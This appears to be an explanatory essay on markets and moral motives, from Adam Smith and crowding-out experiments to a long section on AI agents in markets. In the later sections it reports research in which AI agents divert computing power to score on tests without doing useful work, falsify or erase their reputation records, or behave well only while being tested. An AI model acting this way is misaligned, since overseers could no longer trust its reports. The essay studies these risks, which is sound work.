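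In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith wrote that a society can subsist "as among different merchants, from a sense of its utility", without any love between its members. They exchange services at agreed prices, and nobody owes anyone gratitude. Such a society would be less happy than one held together by affection. But no society could survive if its members were always ready to injure one another. Smith compared society to a building, with kindness as an ornament and justice as the "main pillar" that holds it up.

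Smith wrote that a man can often satisfy the rules of justice in this sense "by sitting still and doing nothing", because they forbid him only to harm other people's lives, property or reputation, or to break his promises to them. He considered theft worse than breach of contract, because a thief takes what people already have, while a broken promise only deprives them of something they expected. In the race for wealth, a man may run as hard as he can, but Smith thought he may not jostle his competitors or throw them down.

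The merchants in this society have no affection for one another, but they have a sense of justice, which makes an offender feel remorse and everyone else resent what he did. Smith thought people feel so little for strangers that without this sense they would attack one another like wild beasts.

Other writers had explained the punishment of crime by its usefulness to society. Smith agreed that punishment is useful but doubted that people want it for that reason, since everybody hates fraud but few have considered what would happen to society without justice. Executing a sentry who falls asleep may be necessary for the army's safety, he wrote, but it always seems too severe, whereas people applaud the execution of a murderer without calculating its benefits. Smith argued from introspection, but later experiments give his view some support. *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May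 Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"* (Bowles, 2008) reviews studies in which many people paid to punish those who had behaved badly, even though they could expect nothing in return.

### Selfish neighbours and selfish judges

Resentment matters because whoever punishes a wrongdoer bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit, which is the free-rider problem that Ng and Shen described. Purely selfish villagers would not chase a thief who had robbed somebody else, but Smith observed that neighbours do run to help when somebody is robbed.

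The village could hire a constable and a judge instead, but they may be selfish too. Suppose a miller owes a baker 100 and refuses to pay. A judge who cares only about money will sell the verdict. Each side would pay up to 100 to win, so the bribe may rise to nearly 100, and the baker's legal right is then worth almost nothing to him even if he wins.

Better rules can help here too. In *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith partly credited competition for fees among English courts with their speed and quality. But the person who brings a case chooses the court, so a judge who lives on fees has a reason to favour plaintiffs. Guards who watch one another in a circle, as Hurwicz suggested, could in principle all be selfish. Each will stay honest if he expects the next to report him, but will take a bribe if he expects the next to share it. Self-interest is consistent with both outcomes, so it can't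 explain why a country has one and not the other.

### Trust that nobody can buy

Even honest courts can't see everything. Arrow (1969), in *The Organization of Economic Activity*, argued that social norms, including moral codes, can make up for market failures. Without some trust in each other, people would have to pay for guarantees and give up many deals that could benefit both sides.

Suppose a miller can produce a load of flour for 80 and a baker values it at 100. If the baker doesn't trust the miller, he spends 12 on testing the flour. If the miller doesn't trust the baker, she spends 10 on securing payment. Together these precautions cost 22, which is more than the surplus of 20, so the miller and baker don't trade. If both were honest, and each knew the other was, they would gain the whole 20 between them.

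The miller can't solve this by selling the baker a promise to be honest, because the baker would have to decide whether to believe the promise. In *The Limits of Organization* (1974), Arrow called trust a lubricant of society and observed that anyone who has to buy it already doubts what he has bought. Reputation can substitute for honesty only where buyers eventually discover the cheating.

In a 1972 essay summarised by the blog *complex self* (2005), Arrow suggested confining ethics to situations where prices fail, since altruism is scarce and people who act on it may not know what others need. He also warned that an ethical code can serve one group at the expense of the rest.

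This advice makes sense if using altruism depletes it, since a society should then save it for where it is needed and rely on prices elsewhere. But if people keep altruism only by practising it, relying on prices may wear it away. Bowles argued that incentives can have this effect. He was criticising a maxim of the philosopher David Hume, Smith's friend, that lawmakers should design institutions for "knaves" who care only about their private interest. Rules that restrain knaves should restrain everyone else too, but the maxim assumes that these rules leave the motives of better people unchanged. When an incentive weakens those motives, economists say that it *crowds them out*.

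### Fines at day-care centres

The best-known example is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, that closed at four in the afternoon. When parents came late, a teacher had to wait with their children. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child (then about $2.70) for parents who were at least ten minutes late, and cancelled it twelve weeks later. The table shows the average number of late pick-ups per centre each week.

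| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The 10-shekel fine was low, roughly the market price of the extra care. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and parents rarely came more than half an hour late.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two main explanations. In one, parents had seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. In the other, the parents were perfectly selfish all along. Their contract didn't specify what would happen if they were late, and they may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. They learned from the fine that the worst they faced was 10 shekels, and cancelling it did not bring back the fear. Gneezy and Rustichini could not rule out either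 explanation. The second easily explains what happened after the fine ended, whereas the first needs the extra assumption that a service, once sold, never becomes a kindness again.

*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) repeated the experiment, again with ten centres and a fine of 10 shekels. The managers agreed to let the economist Ariel Rubinstein telephone them about the study, as he had suggested. Late pick-ups rose again and did not fall when the fine ended. The increase was larger among families who had often been late before the fine. In later online surveys that described a similar situation, people said a fine would make them more punctual, but survey answers are weaker evidence than what these parents did.

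The experiments show that a small penalty can backfire. They are much weaker evidence that such a penalty damages people's morals, because selfish parents could have behaved the same way.

### How much incentives crowd out

Bowles's wider case rests on 41 experiments, in most of which incentives undermined ethical motives. Bowles and Polanía Reyes (2009), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, extended the review to 51 studies and proposed a model of the effect. In slightly simplified form, a person who receives an incentive *s* contributes

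*a* = *g* + *s* + *λ*(1 − *k* − *ms*)

to a shared project. Here *g* is what she would contribute from self-interest alone, and *λ* is what her values add when there is no incentive. A share *k* of that addition disappears as soon as she is offered anything, and a further share *m* disappears for each unit of the incentive.

Suppose *g* is 2, *λ* is 4, *k* is one half and *m* is zero. Without an incentive she contributes 6. An incentive of 1 reduces this to 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, but an incentive of 3 raises it to 2 + 3 + 2 = 7. A small payment or fine can therefore reduce contributions even when a large one would increase them.

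Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala tested incentives of different sizes on 192 German students in 2008. The students contributed to a common fund, and in some groups the largest contributor won a bonus.

| Bonus | Selfish students would contribute | Expected if values and bonus simply added up | Actual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 37 | 37 |
| 12 | 30 | 42 | 38 |
| 60 | 50 | 62 | 53 |

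With no bonus, students gave 12 more than selfish students would have. With the large bonus, they gave only 3 more than selfish students would have given with the same bonus, and that difference could be chance. Crowding out weakened the bonus's effect but did not reverse it, since students still gave 16 more with the large bonus than with none. Some of the extra 12 may reflect confusion about the rules rather than generosity.

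Juan-Camilo Cardenas and his colleagues ran a harsher test with Colombian villagers who made their living from a forest. Each villager chose how much to take from an imaginary forest shared by a group. In the first eight rounds they took less than a selfish person would, though more than was best for the group. Some groups could then talk before each round, but not make binding promises, and they took less than before. Other groups were given a limit and a chance of being fined for exceeding it, though the fine was too small to make a selfish person obey. They kept close to the limit for two rounds, but by the last three they were taking almost as much as selfish people would. They gave up only a fifth as much income to protect the forest as the groups that talked.

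Small penalties worked well in the villages that Ostrom studied, where users made the rules themselves, whereas the experimenters set the Colombian limit. This difference fits one of Bowles's explanations, that an incentive can convey distrust. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld found something similar when they let employers in an experiment impose a minimum level of output. Workers produced less when their employer imposed a minimum, even though it should raise the output of a selfish worker, who would otherwise produce nothing.

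Incentives can reduce cooperation even after they are removed. In an experiment by Josef Falkinger and colleagues, people who had played under an effective incentive contributed 26 percent less once it was removed than people who had never had one. *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (2024) reports eight laboratory experiments in which cooperation also suffered after the incentives ended. These results count against Arrow's view that altruism should be used sparingly, but they cover only hours, and it would take years of evidence to show that markets change character.

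Outside the laboratory, the evidence for crowding out is mixed. *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior* (2024) describes a field experiment in which students collecting for charity raised less when they were paid a little than when they were paid nothing. But according to IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities*, incentives for socially useful behaviour succeed in many cases, and early studies made crowding out look more common than later work has. Crowding out doesn't always happen, but it is a risk, especially when incentives are small or insulting.

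### Mice, money and markets

A separate charge is that markets themselves corrupt people. Falk and Szech (2013) tested this in *Morals and Markets* by offering people money to let a mouse die. The mice were surplus laboratory animals due to be killed, and the experimenters kept alive those that participants saved. When people decided alone, 46 percent took €10 and let the mouse die. In the market version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. In this version, 72 percent of sellers accepted €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

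But people who decided alone did so once, while the traders bargained for ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of trading from that of repetition. They replaced the mouse with a donation of 60 Swiss francs, enough to pay for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. Participants could take up to 20 francs for themselves, but then the patient got nothing. The table shows how many were willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

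| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41% | 69% |
| Two people bargain | 42% | 75% |

Comparing the top left figure with the bottom right reproduces the original result, but bargaining made no significant difference when the number of rounds was the same. Part of the effect of repetition comes from counting each person's least generous choice, since people had ten chances to make an ungenerous one. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's typical choice instead, the figure was 57 percent with or without bargaining, still well above 41 percent. They suggested that people who behave well in one round may feel entitled to behave badly in another.

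This removes the best evidence that the market caused the change but, as Bartling and colleagues acknowledged, it doesn't show that markets in general have no such effect. In both experiments, the "market" consisted of two people dividing an experimenter's money. They produced nothing and had no customers to keep.

### Fairness in fifteen small societies

Defenders of markets often argue that trade teaches people to treat strangers well. For *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd, Samuel Bowles and colleagues ran a bargaining game in fifteen small societies of hunter-gatherers, herders and farmers. One player proposes how to split a sum of money with an anonymous partner. If the partner refuses, neither gets anything. A selfish partner would accept any positive offer, so a selfish proposer would offer almost nothing.

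No society behaved that way. Average offers ranged from 26 percent of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru, who mostly farm and forage as families, to 58 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. People in societies with more market trade made more generous offers and, according to Bowles, were more likely to turn down unfair ones. He suggested that people who deal fairly with strangers prosper in such societies and that others copy them.

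The comparison can't show that trade made people fair, because fair-minded people may find it easier to trade. Markets are not the only source of fairness, since the Lamalera learn to share by hunting whales together. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that markets generally make people selfish.

The Adam Smith Institute's *Markets make us better people* relies on another experiment, in which Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao tested whether buyers and sellers keep caring about harm to outsiders when they trade repeatedly. Many did, and some paid more for goods that caused no harm. This shows that people can behave well in a market, but not that the market made them better, as the institute's title claims. Bartling later cited the same experiment as a reason not to rule out that markets erode morals.

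### How much virtue a market needs

Another defence is that markets need hardly any virtue. The philosopher David Gauthier held that morality does not apply to market exchange under perfect competition. Bowles accepted this where contracts cover everything, because each person then bears all the costs and receives all the benefits of what he does. But an employer can't write an enforceable contract for careful work, and a lender can't collect from a borrower who has nothing. Even where the law is clear, enforcement doesn't fully explain why people obey it. Bowles cites evidence that Americans pay far more tax than they would if they cared only about their expected income.

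The invisible-hand claim therefore holds only in a narrower form than the one this section began with. Participants don't have to care about the outcome for society or the people they trade with if the rules make serving others the best way to gain. But some people have to respect the rules even when they would gain by breaking them. This matters most for those who judge, inspect and punish, and in trades where nobody can check what was delivered.

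They may not have to be a majority. Suppose a cheat can gain 100 by breaking a contract. A corrupt judge will let him off for a bribe of 40, leaving him with 60. An honest judge will make him return the 100 and pay a penalty of 300. If a share *h* of judges are honest and he can't tell which, cheating pays only if

60(1 − *h*) > 300*h*,

which means that fewer than one judge in six is honest. With one honest judge in five, he expects to lose 12 by cheating, and even the knaves keep their contracts.

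Crowding out is most dangerous near that threshold. If a reform that treated all judges as knaves reduced the share of honest ones from one in five to one in ten, the cheat would expect to gain 24, and many people who had kept their contracts out of self-interest would start to break them.

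## AI agents in markets: whether prices and competition can correct misaligned aims

A penalty of 300 deters a knave because he would rather keep the 300. Lawmakers who follow Hume's maxim can assume the worst about a man's morals, but they still need to know that he wants money and fears prison. The designers of an AI agent may not know even that much about what it wants. If such agents do much of the world's buying, selling and producing, market rules will have to work on participants whose aims nobody fully chose.

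### Unknown aims, many copies and nothing to lose

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) surveys how AI agents differ from the people in economic models. Developers build an agent to optimise something, but they can't be sure what it will optimise. They first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it with rewards that, like contracts, can't cover every situation, and often add hidden instructions. Training can also have unintended effects. In one experiment, researchers trained a model only to write computer code with security holes, but when a user was unhappy with a spouse, it suggested hiring an assassin.

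Prices work through what people want. If rye bread sells for more, bakers who want money will bake more rye. Nobody can predict whether an AI agent would do the same without knowing how much weight its aims give to money.

AI agents are also easy to copy, so their mistakes may not cancel out. Suppose 10,000 households each want one loaf a day, and each household's shopping agent buys either none or two, at random. If the mistakes are independent, total orders will typically be within about 100 of the correct 10,000. But if all the agents are copies that make the same mistake on the same day, bakers will receive orders for 20,000 loaves or for none. Hadfield and Koh point out that prices can then stop reflecting what people want. They mention the 2010 "Flash Crash", which wiped out about $1 trillion in roughly 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made it worse.

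The third difference is that an AI agent owns nothing a court could take. It also has no legal identity, so a victim may not know whom to sue. One solution is to register every agent to a person who is responsible for what it does. But courts seldom hold people liable for harm they couldn't foresee or prevent, and someone who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" may foresee very little of what it will do. Another solution is to make the agent a legal person, like a company, and require it to hold assets.

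The size of those assets would matter. Suppose an agent can earn 100 in a way that has a one-in-ten chance of causing 2,000 in damage to other people. The expected damage is 200, so it shouldn't go ahead. But if it has only 300 to pay damages with, it expects to lose 30 and gain 100. Its expected loss would exceed the gain only if it had more than 1,000. Even that would deter only an agent whose aims give weight to money.

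Reputation has similar problems. Hadfield and Koh warn that agents might erase or falsify their records, and an agent with a bad record could be replaced by a copy with no record. They cite Pei, who found that when participants can manipulate their records, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived participants but can sometimes survive among those with medium-length lives.

Some differences between AI agents and people could make cooperation easier. Designers can try to build agents that don't dislike work, which would remove the stallholder's reason to slack. Simple programs can also read each other's code. Suppose two traders each use a program that delivers the goods if the other trader's program is identical and otherwise keeps them. Both will deliver even if they never meet again, because a trader who switched to a dishonest program would get nothing. This kind of check is harder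 with language models, because reading billions of parameters doesn't reveal how a model will behave.

The freedom to choose an agent's aims can also backfire. If two people are dividing a surplus of 10, each may gain by sending an agent that refuses to accept less than 6. If both do so, the agents can't reach a deal and both people lose the whole surplus.

### AI buyers and sellers

Microsoft researchers built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) to study markets in which AI agents represent both customers and businesses. Customers' agents search for businesses, ask questions, negotiate and pay, and the researchers measure how much the customers gain. The leading models came close to the best possible result when search worked perfectly, but did worse as the number of options grew. All of them strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable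 to a business as better quality.

In such a market, a bakery gains more from answering quickly than from baking well, so competition pushes it to spend on speed instead of better bread. A marketplace could collect proposals for a few seconds and show them in random order, much as a batch auction does. Answering faster would then bring no advantage, but an agent that took the first proposal shown would be choosing at random. Better bread would win more sales only if the agents also compared their options. The businesses and customers in these experiments were artificial, so the size of the bias may differ in real shopping.

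Agents that represent people slightly inaccurately can also lose the advantage of being able to search more options. In an earlier version of their chapter, Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang in which AI "clones" look for suitable partners on people's behalf. When suitability depends on many traits, small errors in the clones add up, and people do better by meeting two candidates in person than by sending a clone to search an unlimited number.

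But an agent that misrepresents what its user wants can sometimes help him. The only baker in town, whose loaves cost 2 each to make, earned 2.50 by selling one loaf at 4.50. He would have earned 2.40 by selling two at 3.20. If the first customer's shopping agent mistakenly refuses to pay more than 4, the baker can make at most 2 from one loaf, so he lowers the price to 3.20 and sells two. The first customer saves 1.30, and the second gets a loaf. Hadfield and Koh cite models by Ichihashi and Smolin and by Dai and Koh in which distorted recommendations or purchases lower prices in this way. The effect requires a seller with market power, and an agent that overstated what its user would pay would raise the price.

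### Advice from several misaligned companies

A user might get good advice even if no single adviser is trustworthy, if the advisers are biased in different directions. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) works out when this happens. The paper's example is a doctor who consults AI models supplied by drug companies. Each company wants patients to do well but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug.

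Suppose there are two types of patient and two drugs. Drug A is better for type 1 patients and drug B for type 2. Each company gains an extra 0.3 when the doctor prescribes its drug.

| Patient and drug | Value to doctor | Value to company A | Value to company B | Average of the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, drug A | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Type 1, drug B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
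| Type 2, drug A | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Type 2, drug B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Each company wants every patient to get its own drug. But the average of the companies' values for a treatment is always exactly 0.15 above the doctor's value, so ranking the treatments by that average gives the same order as the doctor's ranking.

In general, let *u*(*a*, *y*) be what action *a* is worth to the user when the facts are *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be what it is worth to company *i*. All these values lie between 0 and 1. Collina and colleagues' condition is that there are weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

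|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

for every action and every set of facts. Here ε measures how far the user's aims are from a weighted average of the companies' aims. For the two drug companies, it is zero. The user doesn't need to know the weights.

Each company commits to a model that answers questions in a fixed way. The user learns how the models behave and makes the best use of them. In equilibrium, no company would gain by releasing a different model while the others kept theirs.

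Suppose half the doctor's patients are of each type, and she learns nothing useful and prescribes drug A to everyone. Company B gets an average of 0.5. If it released an honest model, the doctor would prescribe each drug to the right patients, and company B would get 0.75. It therefore has a reason to be honest, even though it objected only to how little of its drug she prescribed. Company A would fall from 0.8 to 0.75, but it can't stop company B from releasing the model.

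The general proof uses the same idea. Let *V* be the user's expected result in equilibrium and *V*\* her result with a perfectly aligned adviser. Since no company would gain by switching to an honest model, each does at least as well in equilibrium as it would if the user had honest advice. Their weighted average must then also be at least as high. Apart from a constant, that average is within ε of the user's own result, so

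*V* + ε ≥ *V*\* − ε, and therefore *V* ≥ *V*\* − 2ε.

This step works only if honest advice leads to the same decisions whichever company gives it. Collina and colleagues' three results ensure this in different ways.

| How the user behaves | What else the result needs | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|
| Consults every model and makes the best decision she can | An aligned model could tell her exactly which action is best | Within 2ε of an aligned adviser |
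| States her current estimates honestly, and usually but not always picks the action that looks best | An aligned model could teach her roughly what each action is worth | Within 2ε of the best decisions possible, less some further losses |
| Tests every model, then uses only the best one | Nothing more | Within 2ε of an aligned adviser |

The middle result is the weakest in practice. The user picks each action with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of λ times its estimated value. With a higher λ, she makes fewer mistakes, but her choices become more sensitive to small errors in her estimates, which weakens the guarantee. The proof limits those errors by letting the user and a model exchange estimates for many rounds. With two possible actions, guaranteeing estimates within 0.001 in 99 percent of cases would take about 6 × 10²⁶ rounds. Real conversations may settle much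 sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The result for a user who picks one model after testing is easier to apply. Such a user is like a hospital that tries several products before signing a contract. The result assumes that the tests reveal how a model will behave later, so the guarantee would not hold if a model behaved well only during testing.

Listening to several biased advisers isn't enough to correct their biases if they ignore one another. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who gets a payoff of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, in a court where two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor wants convictions and the defence lawyer wants acquittals, and their aims add up exactly to the judge's. If each plans as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict everyone anyway. The defence lawyer presents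 every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones as innocent. Those two groups are equally large, so the judge loses nothing by acquitting them all. A third of the verdicts are then wrong, and the judge's average payoff is 5/3 instead of 2. A prosecutor who knew what the defence was doing would have a reason to expose the guilty.

### How close the average comes

The usefulness of these results depends on ε. In the example, suppose a cheap generic drug is worth 0.65 to every patient. The doctor would prefer it, but neither company earns anything from it. Each company averages 0.75 if the doctor divides patients correctly between drugs A and B, but would get only 0.65 if she learned about the generic, so neither will tell her. Competition between advisers exposes bias that benefits one at another's expense, but not a fact that all of them would rather hide. The condition now holds only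 with an ε of 0.075, so the theorem guarantees only that the doctor loses no more than 0.15. In this case she loses 0.05.

Collina and colleagues also consider developers who all aim for the user's values but miss in random directions. These errors average out as models are added, but slowly. With two actions and two possible states of the world, their formula requires 254 independently trained models for 95 percent confidence that ε is at most 0.1. Far fewer companies train leading models. If those companies use the same training data or copy one another's methods, their models may also share errors, which adding more models won't remove.

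They tested the idea on three sets of data, comparing the best single model with the best weighted average of many.

| Data | Whose values the models should match | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 moral scenarios from ETHICS | An "everyday person" simulated by GPT-4.1 mini | 100 reworded versions of the same instructions | Squared error about 52% lower than the best single model |
| Film ratings from MovieLens | The average human rating | 100 reworded versions of the instructions for a typical viewer | About 71% lower |
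| Political and social opinions from OpinionQA | Individual survey respondents | Nine language models | A weighted combination consistently closer than the best single model |

A simple average did poorly, and on the film data it did worse than the best single model. The right weights therefore matter, although competition doesn't require anyone to calculate them. The opinion data are the most realistic of the three because they compare separately developed models with real people. In the ethics test, the target was a language model, and the other models were variations on it.

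All three tests measure average error, but the theorem depends on the largest error for any action and any facts. An average that is close on most moral questions could still be badly wrong on the one that matters. The researchers also computed equilibria for small markets with up to six AI providers. Users always did at least as well as the theory predicted, and moving from one provider to two usually helped significantly.

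The theory covers only changes that one company makes alone, so it doesn't rule out collusion between providers. It also assumes that all users want the same thing and that companies can find an equilibrium, which is extremely hard to compute even in simpler games.

### When AI agents divert computing power

Competition between advisers works because the user can turn to someone else, but a firm that has handed its production to an AI agent depends on it more heavily. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asks whether market prices would still restrain such an agent. Pinter describes a software company whose agent can use computing power either to write good software or to score well on performance tests without producing the software the company needs.

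Each firm has computing capacity *A*. Its agent uses *a* for productive work and diverts *b* to the unwanted task, where *a* + *b* = *A*. The owner knows the agent's aims but can't control how it uses the capacity. The agent maximises

*m* × profit + ψ log(1 + *b*/*b*₀),

where *m* is the share of profit the firm expects to keep after possible disasters. The second term is the score from the unwanted task. The larger ψ is, the more misaligned the agent is, and *b*₀ determines how quickly additional diversion stops paying.

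Prices restrain diversion through wages. If agents everywhere divert capacity, firms have less work for their engineers, and wages fall. Cheaper engineers make the remaining productive computing more profitable, so diverting it costs the agent more. No firm or agent intends this. In a simple case with a fixed number of workers, output is *a*^0.2, and the value of one more unit of productive computing is

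0.2 × *a*^(−0.8).

If agents divert half of a capacity of 1, that value rises by 74 percent. It would rise by 59 percent even if wages stayed the same, because diversion makes productive computing scarce within each firm. Falling wages therefore add to the restraint in this example, but most of it would exist without them.

The restraint weakens when diversion also makes a disaster affecting many firms more likely. An agent's unauthorised actions might damage other firms, or a failure might spread through shared systems. Pinter assumes that such a disaster reduces profits but not the agent's score, since the agent has already received credit for passing its tests. So the more diversion agents expect from one another, the less profit they expect their firms to keep, and the more attractive the unwanted task becomes.

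In Pinter's main example, the chance of a disaster is 1 − *e*^(−5*X*), where *X* is total diversion, and a disaster destroys 99 percent of output. With a capacity of 1, ψ of 0.023 and *b*₀ of 0.1, the example has three equilibria.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of disaster | Share of profit firms expect to keep | Value of one more productive unit before risk | The same value after risk | Output if no disaster occurs |
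|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 14% | 86% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| 0.35 | 83% | 18% | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| 0.87 | 99% | 2% | 1.02 | 0.02 | 0.66 |

When agents divert 0.87, productive computing is worth about five times as much as when they divert 0.03. But the agents expect their firms to lose almost everything they earn, so the higher price has little effect. The three cases differ only in what agents expect other agents to do. The agents' aims, the technology and the computing capacity are the same.

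The middle equilibrium is unstable, like the middle price in the earlier cheese market. If agents expect slightly more diversion than 0.35, their choices produce even more than they expected, and repeated updating leads them to 0.87. If they expect slightly less, updating leads them to 0.03. Pinter doesn't model how real agents would form these expectations, so the example can't show which outcome is more likely.

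An agent with misaligned aims may also behave well. If ψ is below about 0.0167, the agents divert nothing, because the score isn't worth the lost profit. Between about 0.0167 and 0.020, no diversion and heavy diversion are both equilibria. Above about 0.027, only the equilibrium with heavy diversion remains. A small increase in misalignment can therefore cause a large and sudden change in behaviour.

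The feedback between agents depends on a disaster reducing the score by a smaller proportion than the profit. If it reduced both by the same proportion, expecting a disaster wouldn't make diversion more attractive. A designer could try to make the score as vulnerable as the profit by withholding an agent's reward until it was clear whether any harm had followed.

### How much computing power firms should buy

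Pinter next let owners choose how much computing capacity to install. Each owner allows for diversion by the firm's own agent but takes wages and the risk of disaster as given. When all of them expand, wages rise, which makes productive work less profitable and encourages diversion. The extra diversion raises the risk of a disaster, which encourages still more diversion. The higher risk also harms people directly. Like the herders on the shared pasture, each owner ignores most of this harm.

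In a numerical example, firms install a capacity of 1, but 0.86 would be best for people overall. At a capacity of 1, each 0.200 spent on a little more capacity brings society a benefit of 0.141. People would therefore be better off if all firms cut back slightly together, but no firm would gain by cutting back alone.

This result can reverse when the economy has more than one industry. Suppose people use software and devices together. If device makers install more computing capacity, they produce more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. Productive work then becomes more attractive to software agents. In Pinter's example, software agents divert 61 percent of their capacity and device agents only 0.25 percent. Expanding device makers' capacity reduces total diversion slightly, while expanding software firms' capacity increases it considerably.

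A small charge on computing capacity would therefore help in the software industry but do harm in the device industry. Charging both would still help overall, as it did in all 27 variations that Pinter tried. If people can easily substitute one product for the other, adding computing capacity in either industry doesn't reduce diversion. A government that wanted to charge industries different amounts would have to know all this, which is harder than measuring the damage from factory smoke.

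Owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for useless software. Some of the benefit goes to others, which can lead firms to buy too little. But when every firm checks more carefully, production and wages rise, which makes productive work less rewarding to the agents. Without the risk of a common disaster, firms would buy slightly too much verification. With that risk, they may buy too much or too little, depending on which effect is larger. Moving a little money from computing capacity to verification does raise welfare, however, because it reduces diversion without sacrificing production.

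To get a sense of realistic numbers, Pinter collected three sets of estimates from each of four language models. Their central estimates implied a single equilibrium, with diversion of 1.0 to 6.6 percent and a disaster probability of 0.1 to 1.3 percent. These figures are guesses by AI systems about AI systems, and the low diversion mostly reflects what the models assumed. Some pessimistic scenarios were far worse, and two of the 36 scenarios implied disaster probabilities of about 68 and 83 percent.

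Prices restrain Pinter's agents only because their aims include the firm's profit. An agent that gave profit no weight would divert all its computing, however valuable productive computing became. Real owners might then switch to another supplier, though the model doesn't allow this. Competition could then remove agents that visibly lose money, as it removes high-cost bakers in Alchian's argument. It would be less effective against agents that earn good profits while harming other firms, because their owners would have no reason to replace them.

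### Boundaries and costs inside an AI system

Another approach is to use market rules inside the AI system. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) compares today's usual training method to a city without property rights, where police must supervise every transaction. In this method, people or other models judge a system's answers, and developers adjust the system to produce more of the preferred answers. Chai argues that this may change what a system produces without changing the internal organisation that makes bad behaviour possible, and that people can't supervise every step once systems act on their own for long periods.

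Chai proposes dividing a system into five modules, one each for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation. Each would have its own parameters, memory and computing budget, which would act somewhat like property. A module would get more computing power when it contributed to good results and lose some when it interfered with the others. The boundaries would also make it easier to tell which module caused a failure.

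Suppose the system could save effort by inventing a plausible answer. The knowledge module would detect a conflict with its records, and the modules that invented the answer would bear a cost. Over time, inventing answers would cost more than working them out. People would design the modules, set the initial strength of the links between them, and watch for warning signs, such as the rules module losing nearly all of its computing power.

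The proposal is conceptual, and Chai reports no experiments. Its main difficulty, as with monitoring people, is that penalties discourage invented answers only if the knowledge module catches enough of them. The module can't detect a false claim about something missing from its records.

Harm to outsiders is even harder to price. A false answer may mislead a customer without interfering with any module, so the internal market would give it no price unless the designers added one. Chai accepts that designers must still decide which values to include, and that the modules might settle on bland answers that avoid every penalty but help nobody. Ordinary training would have to continue alongside the new structure. The most similar system that has been tested is the Economy of Minds, but its agents earned money for completing tasks, so it provides little evidence that internal prices can make a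 system honest.

### Who would have money to spend

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that markets could stop serving most people even if AI agents were perfectly obedient. Economies serve human wants largely because people have money to spend, and most people earn it by working. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, people may lose both their income and their influence, without any AI system breaking a rule or seizing power.

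Suppose 100 acres can either grow food for people or hold solar panels for computing, and the rent per acre is the same for both. People get the use of 80 acres if they do 80 percent of the spending and firms run by AI agents do 20 percent, but only 20 acres if those shares are reversed. Nobody has stolen or cheated, and the result can be Pareto efficient, as it was in Coles and Hammond's village where forty people starved.

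Falling wages are a separate problem from misalignment. In one of Pinter's examples, AI takes over more tasks, and labour's share of income falls from 65 to 55 percent. Output rises by 5 percent and wages fall by 11 percent, while the share of computing capacity that agents divert from their owners' aims drops from 11.4 to 6.6 percent. People as a whole still receive all the income in Pinter's model because they own the firms, and the owners' income rises by about 35 percent.

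Hadfield and Koh describe a more extreme model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for people or more AI. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than machines that work properly, and buyers can't perfectly tell the two apart. In every stable equilibrium, the mutants take over, AI produces only AI, and human consumption falls to zero. This result depends heavily on buyers being unable to identify the mutants, much as hidden quality destroys the market for used cars in Akerlof's model. Inspection might prevent it if inspectors could recognise a mutant before it spread.

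One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people will still find work because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI agent can bake 10 loaves an hour or earn 20 an hour from accounting, while a human baker makes 5 loaves an hour. If computing power is scarce, each loaf the agent bakes costs 2 in lost accounting income, so the baker can earn up to 10 an hour. But if anyone can run another copy of the agent for 1 an hour, a loaf costs only 0.10 to bake and the baker can earn no more than 0.50 an hour. Comparative advantage protects wages only while computing power is scarce and valuable. Even when it guarantees people some work, the pay may be too low to live on.

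Ownership is a stronger answer. In Coles and Hammond's village, equal shares of the land kept everyone alive even without wages. People who owned shares in AI firms, or received part of their profits through taxes, could likewise keep their purchasing power without working. Firms would then still have a reason to produce what those people wanted.

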